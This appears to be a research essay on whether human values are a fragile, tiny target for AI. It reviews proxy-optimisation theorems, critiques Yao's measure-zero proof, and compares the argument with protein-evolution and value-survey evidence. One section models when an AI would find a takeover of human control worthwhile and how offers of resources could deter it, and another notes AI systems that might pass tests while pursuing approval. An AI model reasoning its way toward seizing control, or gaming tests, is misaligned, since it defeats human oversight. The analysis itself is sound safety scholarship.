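The extremal Goodhart argument applies to people as well as machines. Carlsmith notes that some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with wonderful experiences inside a simulation, two futures that Yudkowsky describes as worthless. If the friends would still hold these views after careful reflection, Yudkowsky's argument implies that their ideal futures would be about as bad, by his standards, as one full of paperclips.

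People who seem to agree may still want very different futures. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, have a lot in common with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But with unlimited power, a classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss, while a negative utilitarian might prefer it empty. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral systems to train lines that share a stretch of track and then end on opposite sides of the map.

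One possible reply is that humans would agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. It is also hard to reconcile with what Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, have written about AI. Yudkowsky argues that reality corrects false beliefs, because they lead to wrong predictions, but that nothing similar corrects a goal. Soares expects the first AI minds to have many conflicting drives, and thinks the goals they end up with will depend on the details of how they resolve the conflicts. Human minds seem much the same, so anyone who holds that people would converge and AIs would not has to give some further reason. People have similar bodies, genes and ways of learning from one another, but nobody has shown that these similarities are enough to make their values converge.

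Carlsmith himself thinks that a great many humans, if given complete power, would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. If he is right, values can differ by at least as much as some people's do without ruining the outcome, and an AI whose errors were similar in kind and size might also be acceptable. Otherwise, each person's values are a separate target, and there is no single set of "human values" for an AI to hit.

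He also points out that people have never had to share the same values to live together. They rely partly on checks and balances, so nobody has to find out what a neighbour would do with unlimited power. But a balance of power among AIs would not by itself protect humans. If one AI wanted paperclips, another staples and a third thumb-tacks, they might keep each other in check and still leave nothing for humans.

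### Which takeover arguments need fragility

The fragility of value is most directly relevant to what an AI would do with the world once it had control. It is only sometimes relevant to the separate question of whether an AI would try to take control.

The argument that a vastly more capable AI would take over because it could do so easily doesn't depend on value being fragile. Suppose an AI values a world under its own control at 100, a world under human control at 99, and a failed takeover at 0, and has no objection to the methods involved. Its goals are then close to ours and value is not fragile between us, but it would still gain from a takeover that was certain to succeed.

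The result is different if the attempt might fail. If the AI values a human-run world at 99, it should try only if its chance of success is above 99%. If it values that world at 1, because human values pushed to their limit would be nearly worthless to it, any chance above 1% is enough. In this case fragility makes conflict much more likely. The roles are also reversed from Yudkowsky's essay, because the AI stands to lose nearly everything if humans stay in charge.

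People could narrow that gap without making the AI's goals any closer to their own. If they credibly promised it enough resources to raise the value it placed on a human-run world from 1 to 60, an attempt would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above 60%. People would have to give up little to satisfy an AI that could get most of what it wanted from a small amount of resources.

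## Two formal models of missing value dimensions

Yudkowsky argued from examples that leaving out a single value can ruin everything else. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a theorem with a similar conclusion. Under demanding assumptions, a machine that optimises an incomplete list of what people want will eventually reduce their well-being to an arbitrarily low level. Jasper Yao (2025) makes a more sweeping claim, that the safe settings of a neural network's weights have zero volume, but the proof doesn't work.

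### A machine that knows part of the list

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the world by L attributes, and people would always like more of each. A constraint limits which combinations are possible. In effect, the attributes draw on one shared resource, so raising one leaves less room to raise the others. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

People can't write down everything they care about, so they give the machine a *proxy*, an objective that depends on only J of the L attributes. The machine then changes the world bit by bit until the proxy is as high as the constraint allows, or keeps raising it forever if it has no maximum.

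The first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to increase something in the proxy. Reaching the floors may do little harm if they are at acceptable levels.

The second theorem gives the condition for unlimited harm, which is that, for any level of utility, the possible states with at least that much utility form a bounded region. Roughly, if you change the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or bad. Under this condition, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility down to any level you choose, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The condition is also necessary, because where it fails, there is an incomplete proxy and a way of optimising it that keeps bringing utility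 back up to some fixed level.

### Two attributes and one budget

Suppose a town cares about income and clean air, and the two can't add up to more than 10 units. The first unit of either is worth 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on, so z units are worth 1 − 2^(−z). Negative amounts of clean air stand for pollution, and each unit of pollution does twice as much damage as the last. The town starts with 2 units of income and 8 of clean air, and tells a machine to maximise income.

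| Income | Clean air | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.94 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 15 | −5 | −30 |
| 20 | −10 | −1,022 |

The machine helps at first, because the town has more clean air than it needs and too little income. The best split is 5 and 5, but nothing makes the machine stop there.

This example also shows how the proof works. Every state worth at least 1 has an income below 10, so once the machine has pushed income to 10 or more, the state must be worth less than 1, whatever route the machine took. The same reasoning works for any other level of value, with a different limit on income.

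How bad the outcome is depends on how bad the air can get. If the air can't get worse than 0, the machine stops at a total of 1.00, about half of the best possible total. Utility can become "arbitrarily low" only if the utility scale has no lower limit. If a worthless universe scores 0 and nothing scores less, the proof can show at most that utility falls close to 0.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Utility rises at first and then falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell report that every pair of proxy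 attributes eventually leaves the designers worse off than at the start.

But the loss in this example is limited if no attribute can go below zero. The machine ends with about 7.1 units each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1, or 71% of the 20 that an equal division would give. With a hundred attributes and the same formula, a machine whose objective included 99 of them would keep 99.5% of the possible value. The theorem's drastic conclusion depends much more on how far an omitted attribute can fall, and how much that hurts, than on how many attributes are omitted.

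### What makes every attribute necessary

The crucial assumption is that every attribute uses some of the shared resource. The machine can therefore always raise its proxy score by sacrificing an attribute that the proxy leaves out. The bounded-region condition ensures that gains in other attributes can't make up for the loss.

The result also depends on the proxy giving the omitted attributes no weight at all. Suppose the machine in the town gave clean air a thousandth of its proper weight, with the same diminishing returns. Even if pollution had no limit, it would stop with clean air at about 0.02 and a total value of 1.01, which is poor but far better than −1,022. Including an attribute isn't always enough, though. A machine that maximised income plus 0.9 times clean air, with no diminishing returns, would give up clean air without limit, because trading a unit of it for a unit of income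 would always raise the machine's score by 0.1.

The theorem doesn't apply if attributes rise together. Suppose cleaner air keeps workers healthy, so that income can be at most 5 plus half the amount of clean air, and clean air can be at most 10. A machine that maximizes only income will clean the air as much as possible, and both attributes will reach 10. In a perhaps more realistic case, clean air helps income only up to a point. If income peaks at 10 when clean air is at 3, the machine stops there with a total of 1.87. The town would have liked cleaner air, but it hasn't lost much.

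We can't tell from everyday correlations which of these cases we are in. Towns with larger budgets can afford both more income and cleaner air, so the two may be correlated across towns even though each town has to trade one for the other. A very capable machine could also change the case by replacing the workers with robots. Healthy workers would then no longer add to income, and cleaner air would again mean less income. Arbital's example of freedom and happiness is similar.

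### The remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can avoid these losses in several ways, one of which is to have the machine leave every omitted attribute unchanged. If the town starts with 2 units of income and 5 of clean air, 3 units of the budget are unused. A machine that must keep the air at 5 can raise income to 5 and reach the best possible total. When the omitted attributes are fixed, any increase in a suitably chosen proxy raises utility by the same amount. However, it is difficult to get a machine to preserve a large set of things that nobody has listed for it.

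Another remedy is to keep changing the proxy. This guarantees nothing by itself, because the machine might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before anyone could react. In the worst case, people can do no better than switch the machine off immediately. The model therefore includes an efficiency assumption, that the machine takes from omitted attributes only as much as it needs for the proxy.

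If the machine is efficient, the proxy should contain the attributes for which a little more of the resource would currently do the most good. In the town, when income is 2 and clean air is 8, a little extra income is worth 64 times as much as the same amount of extra clean air. The town should ask for income and stop the machine when both reach 5. Each step is sure to be an improvement only if the change is small, so the machine must act slowly compared with the people supervising it. It must also let them change its objective.

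The strongest result combines the two remedies. At each step, people name just two attributes, the one where extra resources would do the most good and the one where they would do the least, and the machine leaves the rest unchanged. If utility and the constraint are smooth and returns don't increase, this process converges on the best possible state. It would work for a hundred attributes as well as for four. More attributes would add work without making the problem exponentially harder, but people would have to know at every step how much a little more of each one was worth.

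### Yao's proof that safe policies have no volume

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) studies policies, which are rules that turn inputs into actions. He claims that the neural network weights that produce a safe policy form a set of *measure zero*. A line on a sheet of paper has measure zero because it has length but no area, so a randomly thrown dart with an infinitely sharp point would have no chance of hitting it. If he is right, randomly chosen weights would have no chance of producing a safe policy.

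Yao calls a network safe if its safety margin, the shortest distance from any input to the boundary where the network's decision changes, is at least ε. He argues by contradiction, supposing that the safe settings of the weights have some volume. By a standard theorem, safe settings then fill nearly all of any small enough ball around at least one safe setting. He says that some change to the weights will almost always reduce the margin. He infers that every ball around that safe setting, however small, contains an unsafe one, and takes this to be the contradiction.

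The inference fails because a smaller margin may still be large enough. For example, a toy network might have one weight, w, between 0 and 2. It behaves safely when w is at most 1, its margin is 1 − w, and the required margin is 0.1. At w = 0.5, increasing w reduces the margin, as Yao says, but the network meets the requirement until w passes 0.9. Every setting within 0.4 of 0.5 is therefore also safe, and 45% of the full range meets the requirement.

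The same reasoning applies to large networks, where Yao's premises imply the opposite of his conclusion. He says that the margin changes continuously with the weights. So if a network has any margin to spare, all weight settings close enough to its own must also be safe, and together they have nonzero volume.

Even an unsafe setting in every ball wouldn't produce a contradiction, because the unsafe settings could still take up no volume. Fractions, for example, appear in every stretch of the number line but take up no length. Yao would need to show that unsafe settings take up a substantial part of each ball.

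The result also doesn't hold for perfect safety. The toy network makes no errors for any w up to 1, which is half of its range. Never doing something catastrophic usually means keeping some quantity on the right side of a threshold, and a wide range of values may do that.

### The extension to small errors

Yao recognises that engineers don't demand perfection, so he tries to extend the result to policies with a small error rate. He starts from the claim that perfectly safe policies have measure zero. He then cites a lemma that is not in the paper to claim that, for any permitted error, the policies within some smaller error also have measure zero. He says that the policies within the permitted error are a subset of those within the smaller one, so they must have measure zero too.

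This is backwards. Allowing more errors makes the set larger, because a policy that errs in 1% of cases also meets a 2% limit, and a larger set can have volume even if a small part of it has none. Yao also assumes that the error changes continuously with the weights. If even one network were perfectly safe, then for any limit above zero, all networks with close enough weights would also meet the limit, and the set would have some volume.

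In his own simulation, he drew 50,000 simple linear policies at random, and 186 of them (0.372%) had less than a 1% chance of causing a hazard. He presents this as support for the measure-zero claim, but a set of measure zero would have contained none of them. Finding one such policy takes about 269 random tries on average, or 8 bits of selection. Most of the other policies can't have been very dangerous either, since the most common hazard rates were between 5% and 8%. A limit of 10% would have let many more through.

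Yao released the paper as a preprint in June 2025, and no journal or conference appears to have published it. He says he is still working on a computer-checked version of the main proofs. No published reply seems to work through the measure-zero argument. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2025) lists the measure-zero claim among results that Yao "proves". *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites only a separate result, that checking whether a policy is safe can be as hard as checking whether a logical formula is true for every input. Großmann notes that worst-case results like this don't make every system hard to check. They also concern the difficulty of checking a given policy, which could be high even if most policies were safe.

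### What an exact target costs to find

If safety did require an exact equality, the safe set would have measure zero, but so do many harmless sets. The set of networks whose first weight is exactly 0.5 has measure zero, and so does any individual network, including every one in use today. The chance that somebody is exactly 170 centimetres tall is also zero, yet many people are within a centimetre of that height. Real computers store weights with limited precision, and a 16-bit weight has at most 65,536 possible values, so each value is a nonzero fraction of the possibilities.

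Volume therefore depends on the tolerance, as it did for correlated scores. Yao argues reasonably that the tolerance should shrink as AI becomes more powerful, because worse possible disasters require a lower chance of failure. He suggests that society will demand an error rate of one in a billion or less. So the target for a powerful system could be extremely small, but how small depends on how many independent quantities must be within the tolerance.

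Yao also counts policies directly. A policy that turns m yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output must give an answer for each of the 2^m combinations of inputs, so there are 2^(2^m) possible policies. He assumes that only one is safe, which is one in 65,536 for four inputs and about one in 10^308 for ten. This is the product rule with p = 0.5 and a separate requirement for each combination of inputs. If safety required a particular answer for only ten of the 1,024 combinations of ten inputs, one policy in 2^10, or 1,024, would be safe.

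Yao's estimate of how many samples a search would need depends even more on the assumption that the requirements are independent. He says that finding a safe setting in a network with a million parameters would take about 2^1,000,000 random samples, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This assumes that every parameter matters separately and has a 50% chance of being right. If safety depended on only ten directions in weight space, each again with a 50% chance, about a thousand samples would be enough. Researchers can investigate how many directions matter by measuring the volumes around trained networks.

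Developers usually train networks by gradient descent rather than random sampling. Each step adjusts all the weights at once in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Suppose the error is shaped like a bowl, with its lowest point at the only safe setting. That point has measure zero, but if each step halves the remaining distance to it, ten steps bring the network about a thousand times closer, whether it has two weights or a million.

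Yao answers that a training path will almost never meet a thin enough set, much as a fly wandering around a room will almost never touch a particular thread. But he assumes both that the safe set is that thin and that the path doesn't aim at it. A ball rolling into a bowl, for example, does reach the bottom, or close to it. The comparison with the bowl, in turn, assumes that the training error measures safety accurately. Yao is more convincing when he says that a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance will seldom appear in fewer than a million examples, which leaves the model little to learn from.

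### What the number of dimensions does in each model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem requires only two dimensions, one in the proxy and one outside it. It may support the small-target argument's second premise, that a goal must succeed on every dimension, but only where values compete and can fall very far. The number of dimensions still affects how likely people are to omit something, because a longer list gives them more chances to forget an attribute.

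Yao gets the very large numbers he needs by counting parameters and combinations of inputs, not values. Adding parameters to a network doesn't increase the number of things people value. It could even make safe settings more common, if many of the extra parameters had no effect on safety.

A third model, in Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, includes the number of things people want more directly. In it, a group of people and AI systems must reach approximate agreement on M objectives with high probability. Nayebi proves a lower limit on how much they have to communicate, and shows that once the group or the list of objectives is large enough, no amount of computing power can get around this limit. Even perfectly rational participants therefore have to communicate a lot when the list is long. But the user of the model has to supply M, and finding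 it for human values requires evidence about people.

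## How rare working proteins are among all sequences

Biologists were arguing about how rare working proteins are long before AI researchers argued about how small a target human values make, and biologists can test their estimates in a laboratory. A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually folds into a particular shape, and cells use proteins for most of their chemistry. Each position in the chain holds one of 20 amino acids, so there are 20^150, or about 10^195, possible chains of length 150. Biologists call the set of all possible chains *sequence space*.

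### Maynard Smith's word game

Salisbury (1969), in *Natural Selection and the Complexity of the Gene*, argued that evolution by natural selection conflicts with another basic idea in biology, that each gene specifies a unique sequence. He calculated that there are vastly more possible sequences than proteins that could have existed since life began. Mutation would then have almost no chance of producing a working protein, so natural selection would have nothing to select.

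In *Natural selection and the concept of a protein space*, the British biologist Maynard Smith (1970) replied with a word game he had already used in *The Limitations of Molecular Evolution* (1962). Players turn one word into another by changing one letter at a time, and every step must be a real word. WORD becomes GENE in four moves, through WORE, GORE and GONE. There are 456,976 four-letter strings, but a player never has to search them all, because only 100 are one letter away from any given word.

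In the comparison, letters stand for amino acids and words for working proteins. The protein at each step has to work, because selection would usually eliminate a broken one before a second mutation could repair it. For proteins to evolve, the working ones must therefore form a network that can be crossed one mutation at a time.

According to Maynard Smith, working proteins form a network if fN is greater than 1, where N is the number of proteins one mutation away from a working protein and f is the fraction of them that are at least as good in some environment. A protein of 100 amino acids has 1,900 neighbours (19 alternatives at each position), but the genetic code allows a single mutation to reach only about 1,000 of them. N is therefore about 1,000, so more than one in 1,000 of these neighbours must be at least as good as the original.

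The share of all sequences that work can be far lower than that, because a neighbour of a working protein is much more likely to work than a random sequence is. If one neighbour in 1,000 works, a lineage can take a hundred steps in about 100,000 tries, however many possible sequences there are.

Eight-letter English words don't allow this, because they form small clusters separated by nonsense. Maynard Smith assumed that evolution had happened through random mutations and inferred that proteins must be more like four-letter words. He didn't prove this, but he had some independent support, since evidence was accumulating that many mutations make little difference to how a protein works. He treated the origin of life as a separate problem, because the first proteins had no working neighbours to start from. The share of all sequences that work would matter a great deal for them.

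### Two ways to estimate the share

Douglas Axe published the best-known low estimate in 2004, and advocates of intelligent design have often cited it as evidence against evolution. *Axe (2004) and the evolution of enzyme function* (2007), a critical review on the evolution blog The Panda's Thumb, explains how he reached his estimate.

Axe studied a 153-amino-acid section of an enzyme that protects bacteria by breaking down penicillin and related antibiotics. He expected the natural enzyme to tolerate so many mutations that testing it wouldn't show the minimum an enzyme needs to work. So he made a weakened version, which differed from the natural one at 22% of its positions and worked at 25°C but not at 37°C. He then partly randomised each of four clusters of ten positions, keeping the general pattern of oily and water-loving amino acids. Bacteria that survived a low dose of antibiotic had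 a variant that still worked.

In two of the clusters, about three variants in 10,000 worked. In another, one in 100,000 did. Axe found no working variants in the last cluster and, from the number tested, put the share at no more than two in 100,000. Averaged over the clusters, these results correspond to a 38% chance of success at each position. He raised 0.38 to the power of 153 and got about one in 10^64. This is the product rule from the small-target argument, with p = 0.38 and k = 153.

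That figure covers only sequences with the enzyme's pattern of oily and water-loving amino acids. Axe estimated that one sequence in 10^33 has this pattern. The Panda's Thumb multiplies the two shares to get one in 10^97 for working versions of this particular fold. Axe's most quoted figure, one in 10^77, is a larger share because it includes other folds that might do the same job.

Keefe and Szostak (2001), in *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, instead looked for working proteins among random ones. They made 6 trillion proteins, each with 80 random amino acids, and attached each protein to the RNA molecule that encoded it. They selected the proteins that bound to ATP, a molecule that cells use to carry energy, then used the attached RNA to make more copies of them and repeated the selection. They found four new ATP-binding proteins, which seemed unrelated to one another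 or to any known natural protein.

According to *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins* (Brem, 2001), they estimated that about one random protein in 10^11 would work. This is higher than four in 6 trillion, presumably because the procedure can lose working proteins. After eight rounds of selection, 6.2% of the collection bound ATP. If the estimate is right, selection had made binders about 6 billion times more common, an average of 17 times per round. Szostak still thought them rare, commenting in ASBMB's *Close to a miracle* that "getting function from randomness is hard."

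The Panda's Thumb also gives estimates for a repressor protein, which switches genes off, and for the enzyme chorismate mutase. Researchers obtained these estimates by mutating natural versions of the proteins, as Axe did. The table's last column gives the value of p that would produce each share under the product rule.

| What has to work | Length | Estimated share | Equivalent p per position |
|---|---|---|---|
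| ATP binding, by any structure | 80 | 1 in 10^11 | 0.73 |
| Chorismate mutase | 93 | 1 in 10^24 | 0.55 |
| Axe's enzyme function, by any fold | 153 | 1 in 10^77 | 0.31 |
| Lambda repressor | 92 | 1 in 10^63 | 0.21 |

The repressor and chorismate mutase are almost the same length, yet their estimates differ by 39 orders of magnitude. We can therefore infer very little about the share from k.

### Why the estimates are 66 orders of magnitude apart

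Axe's estimate differs from Keefe and Szostak's by a factor of 10^66. Protein length explains only a little of this difference. Even if each extra amino acid lowered the odds as much as each of the first 80 did on average, a 153-amino-acid ATP binder would occur about once in 10^21 sequences, which would account for ten of the 66 orders of magnitude.

The tasks were also very different. Axe's enzyme had to break down an antibiotic well enough to keep a cell alive, while the random proteins only had to stick to ATP, using any structure. The ATP binder that Keefe and Szostak studied most closely is less stable and less soluble than most natural proteins. According to *Structural Insights into the Evolution of a Non-Biological Protein*, it stays folded and dissolved only when there is plenty of ATP around it.

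Selection in a test tube can also produce enzymes. *Potential Origin of Primordial Protein Enzymes* (Pohorille, 2007) describes how Seelig and Szostak isolated a new enzyme from 4 trillion small proteins. But those proteins differed only slightly from one another, so we can't infer from this result how common enzymes are among completely random chains.

Axe changed ten positions at a time and then extrapolated to 153, so his estimate of one in 10^64 depends on which positions are typical. It would become one in 10^54 if every position were like those in his two most tolerant clusters, and one in 10^76 if every position were like those in the cluster where one variant in 100,000 worked. Those two estimates are 22 orders of magnitude apart.

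The Panda's Thumb adds that the weakened enzyme was unusually sensitive to mutation, so the sequences near it are a poor guide to those near the natural enzyme. Other natural enzymes, with an unrelated structure, break down the same antibiotics, and nobody knows how many more such structures are possible. Axe's final figure accounts for other folds, but he had to estimate how common they were.

Direct selection avoids the extrapolation, but it can only find functions that are fairly common. An experiment with 6 trillion proteins would almost certainly miss a function that occurs once in 10^77 sequences. Direct selection may also find proteins that would be useless to a living thing. The two estimates could therefore both be roughly right about different functions. The share of working proteins can be defined only for a particular function and a required level of performance, just as a target's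 volume can be defined only for a particular tolerance.

The difference matters most when there is no existing protein to modify. The Panda's Thumb estimates that 1,000 litres of pond water contain about 10^12 bacteria. If each bacterium's descendants eventually produced one new random protein, Keefe and Szostak's rate implies that about ten of those proteins would bind ATP. At Axe's rate, we shouldn't expect even one working enzyme from a billion billion times as much water.

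### Whether the effects of mutations add up

Extrapolating from ten positions to 153 assumes that changes in one part of the protein don't affect which changes the other parts can tolerate. More recent experiments have changed many positions at once to see how mutations combine.

Faure, Martí-Aranda and colleagues (2024), in *The genetic architecture of protein stability*, studied a small section of a signalling protein. They chose 34 mutations at different positions, which can combine in about 17 billion ways. They measured about 129,000 of these combinations in yeast that grew faster when more of the protein was present.

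They then tried to predict the results with a simple model in which each mutation adds a fixed amount to the protein's folding energy, and a curve converts the total into the share of molecules that are folded. When fitted only to proteins with one or two mutations, the model explained half of the variation among the new combinations, most of which had at least 13 mutations. Refitting it to the combinations raised this to 63%, and letting pairs of mutations interact raised it to 72%.

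So a mutation's effect on energy is largely the same whatever other mutations are present, but this doesn't make working proteins common. The team picked the 34 mutations because it expected them to be compatible, and its model predicts that fewer than 0.1% of proteins with ten random mutations would fold.

The positions' energy contributions add up to a total, and the protein folds if the total is good enough, so a helpful mutation in one place can make up for a harmful one elsewhere. The positions contribute independently, but they don't each have to pass a test. The second premise of the small-target argument requires that they do, so the result doesn't justify multiplying the chances of success at each position.

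The product rule can then be badly wrong. Suppose a toy protein has 100 positions, each equally likely to be good or bad, and works if at least 70 are good. About one random sequence in 25,000 works.

Suppose a researcher who doesn't know this randomises ten positions of a working sequence and extrapolates to all 100. If the sequence has exactly 70 good positions, including seven of the ten, then 17% of the variants work. Extrapolation gives one in 44 million, which is far too low. If all 100 positions start out good, every variant works, and extrapolation gives 100%. So Axe had a good reason to avoid the robust natural enzyme, and his critics had a good reason to distrust the weakened one.

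Biologists disagree about how general these simple rules are. *Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor* explains that if a mutation's effect depends strongly on the rest of the sequence, the landscape may be rugged, with many good sequences that evolution can't reach. *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships* (Park, Metzger and Thornton, 2024) argues that earlier studies exaggerated how strongly mutations interact. Many of these studies described every sequence by how it differed from one reference sequence, which made measurement noise and local quirks look like complicated interactions.

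Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, reply that the new method is mathematically equivalent to one that many of the earlier studies used. They think both sides inferred the same landscapes and disagree only about how to interpret the numbers that describe them.

Evidence from other proteins mostly favours simple rules for stability, at least among related sequences. *Site-saturation mutagenesis of 500 human protein domains* fitted additive energy models to 26 families of protein domains. The median correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.80, or 0.66 for family members left out of the fitting. Predictions were usually best for sequences similar to those used in fitting. Faure and colleagues suspect that complicated interactions matter more as sequences become less similar.

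Counting stable proteins would overstate how many work, because a stable protein may still fail to do its job. *Genetics, energetics, and allostery in proteins with randomized cores and surfaces* (Escobedo, Voigt and colleagues, 2025) found vast numbers of amino acid combinations that make stable cores and surfaces. But new cores often disrupted a protein's function indirectly, by affecting a distant part of the protein.

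### Gyges's comparison with creationism

Gyges argues that Yudkowsky and his colleagues, in their small-target argument about AI, make the same mistake about minds that creationists make about proteins and body shapes. Creationists count the possible forms, observe that almost none would function, and conclude that nature could not have produced the ones that do.

According to Gyges, both arguments treat a search made of many small steps as if it were a single leap. Natural selection keeps what works in each generation, so progress accumulates. Things that work also tend to resemble other things that work. The proteins that let people see red and green are about 96% alike, so evolution could easily get one from the other, although it would be very unlikely to produce either from scratch.

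The protein research supports this part of the comparison. Even if Axe's estimate is correct, it only gives the odds that a random sequence works. Maynard Smith's condition depends instead on how many neighbours of a working protein also work. In AI, experiments that search at random near a trained network's weights can test whether the networks close to a good one are also good.

A step-by-step search tends to stay near its starting point, as *Descent from a common ancestor restricts exploration of protein sequence space* (Isakova, Streltsova and colleagues, 2026) argues for evolution. For AI, this is reassuring only if the search starts near an acceptable goal, as it may after training on human writing.

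However, evolution has no particular target, so any protein that helps an organism reproduce counts as a success. AI developers want a system with particular aims, so their task is more like selecting proteins for a chosen job, as biologists do. This comparison supports the view that developers could miss their target, because biologists sometimes get a protein that passes the test but isn't what they wanted.

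Brem reports, for example, that some proteins in Keefe and Szostak's early rounds seem to have used their attached RNA to bind ATP. The test selected whatever stuck, but the researchers wanted proteins that could bind by themselves. Similarly, Axe's weakened enzyme kept bacteria alive at 25°C but failed at 37°C, so a test at 25°C alone would have missed the failure.

A smooth landscape makes it easy to find something that passes the test, even if it passes for the wrong reason. AI systems with different goals can act alike in every test, so one whose goal is approval may be mistaken for one whose goal is to help people. This problem is smaller in protein evolution because selection acts on what a protein does in the organism's actual surroundings, although those surroundings can change.

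Biologists can also make their tests harder. They purified eight of the later ATP binders and studied them without the RNA. *Structural Insights into the Evolution of a Non-Biological Protein* describes a search for versions that stayed folded more reliably, in which biologists added chemicals that make proteins unfold and kept the proteins that still bound ATP. AI developers can similarly test their systems in more situations, but they can't safely give a system control of the world to see what it does.

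Gyges accepts that careless developers could cause a disaster. But if developers take small steps, Gyges expects things to go very wrong only when they badly misjudge how large a step they have taken or how well they understand their existing systems. People who worry that a system could behave well in every test while having the wrong goal think the second mistake is likely. Their worry doesn't depend on how many possible minds there are, so the flaw in the creationist argument doesn't refute it.

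## How many dimensions surveys find in human values

In decades of surveys about what people value, psychologists have counted between two and 24 dimensions. If human values had only four independent dimensions, and one goal in ten fell within tolerance on each, one goal in 10,000 would be acceptable. Specifying an acceptable goal would then take only about 13 bits of information. But these studies mostly measure how people differ, and an AI's goal could also be wrong on things people agree on.

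### How a questionnaire produces factors

Suppose a psychologist asks a thousand people how important four things are to them: helping others, treating everyone equally, getting rich and being in charge. She then calculates the correlation between each pair of answers and gets this (invented) table:

| | Helping | Equality | Getting rich | Being in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping | 1 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
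| Equality | 0.6 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Getting rich | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Being in charge | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |

Principal component analysis of this table gives four directions, whose variances add up to 4 because each of the four answers has a variance of 1. The largest direction, with a variance of 2, contrasts helping and equality with wealth and control. The second, with a variance of 1.2, separates people who rate everything high from people who rate everything low. The last two have variances of 0.4 each and describe differences within the pairs, such as caring more about helping than about equality.

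*Factor analysis*, a closely related method, treats each answer as the sum of a part that comes from a few hidden factors and a part specific to that question. Two factors with a correlation of −1/3 reproduce every correlation in the table exactly. The psychologist might name them concern for others and ambition, and she would report two dimensions. But the factors account for only 60% of the variation in each answer. Some of the other 40% comes from careless answering, and some reflects real differences in values, because a person can care a lot about helping and hardly at all about equality.

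Researchers who already have a theory use confirmatory factor analysis. They decide beforehand which questions belong to which factor, then check how closely the model reproduces the correlations between answers. One common measure of this is the comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect match, and many researchers look for at least 0.90.

### Schwartz's circle of values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz published the best-known theory of this kind in *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992), using evidence from 20 countries. He proposed ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (caring for people one knows) and universalism (caring for all people and for nature). He arranged them in a circle with two axes. One contrasts openness to change with conservation, and the other contrasts self-enhancement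 with self-transcendence (putting others' interests above one's own).

*Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* explains that behaviour that expresses one value probably also expresses its neighbours on the circle and conflicts with the values on the opposite side. For instance, defying authority expresses both self-direction and stimulation but conflicts with conformity.

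Schwartz thought of the values as a continuum, like the colours on a colour wheel, and described the boundaries between them as arbitrary. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012), Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues redrew those boundaries, dividing the same circle into 19 narrower values. Security, for example, became personal security and societal security. An earlier study in Italy, Spain and Germany had shown why such a split might be useful. People who cared strongly about order and stability in society tended to think that immigration had bad consequences, but how much people cared about their own safety didn't predict their views on immigration.

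To test the new theory, the team gave 57 questions to 6,059 people in ten countries, about two-thirds of them students. Each question describes a person, and respondents rate how similar that person is to them. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* quotes an item from a later version: "It is important to her to care for nature". The team dropped nine questions that fitted poorly and moved another to a different value. The 19-factor model then had a fit index of 0.915 among people who answered on a six-point scale and 0.892 among those who used an 11-point scale.

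The team also drew two-dimensional maps that put questions close together if people answered them similarly. In 80% of the samples, at least 17 of the 19 values had their own region, and the order around the circle was mostly as predicted, although benevolence and universalism had swapped places.

Other researchers have had similar results with a revised questionnaire. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch tested it on 53,472 people and could measure 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups. In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave it to 9,590 people in China and reported that it consistently measured all 19.

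People's values must vary in at least three dimensions, even though they fit on a flat map. If 19 values varied in only two dimensions, each would be a direction on a circle, and at least two of them would lie within 19 degrees of each other (360 divided by 19). Those two values would have a correlation of at least 0.94. But Schwartz and colleagues found no correlation above 0.80 between any two of their factors, even though their model separates the factors from errors in individual questions. The values still fit on a flat map because this kind of mapping mainly preserves which pairs of questions are more alike than others, not how alike they are.

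The average correlation between two values was only 0.18 on the six-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.23. If every value has the same variance, these figures imply a participation ratio of about 7.5, compared with about 6.5 on the 11-point scale. The same set of answers can therefore yield two axes, a participation ratio of about seven, or a list of 10 or 19 values, and none of these numbers depends on a tolerance.

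### Countries instead of people

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel mapped the world's cultures on only two dimensions, which *The interplay of migration and cultural similarity between countries* describes. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as environmental protection, equality and having a say in decisions.

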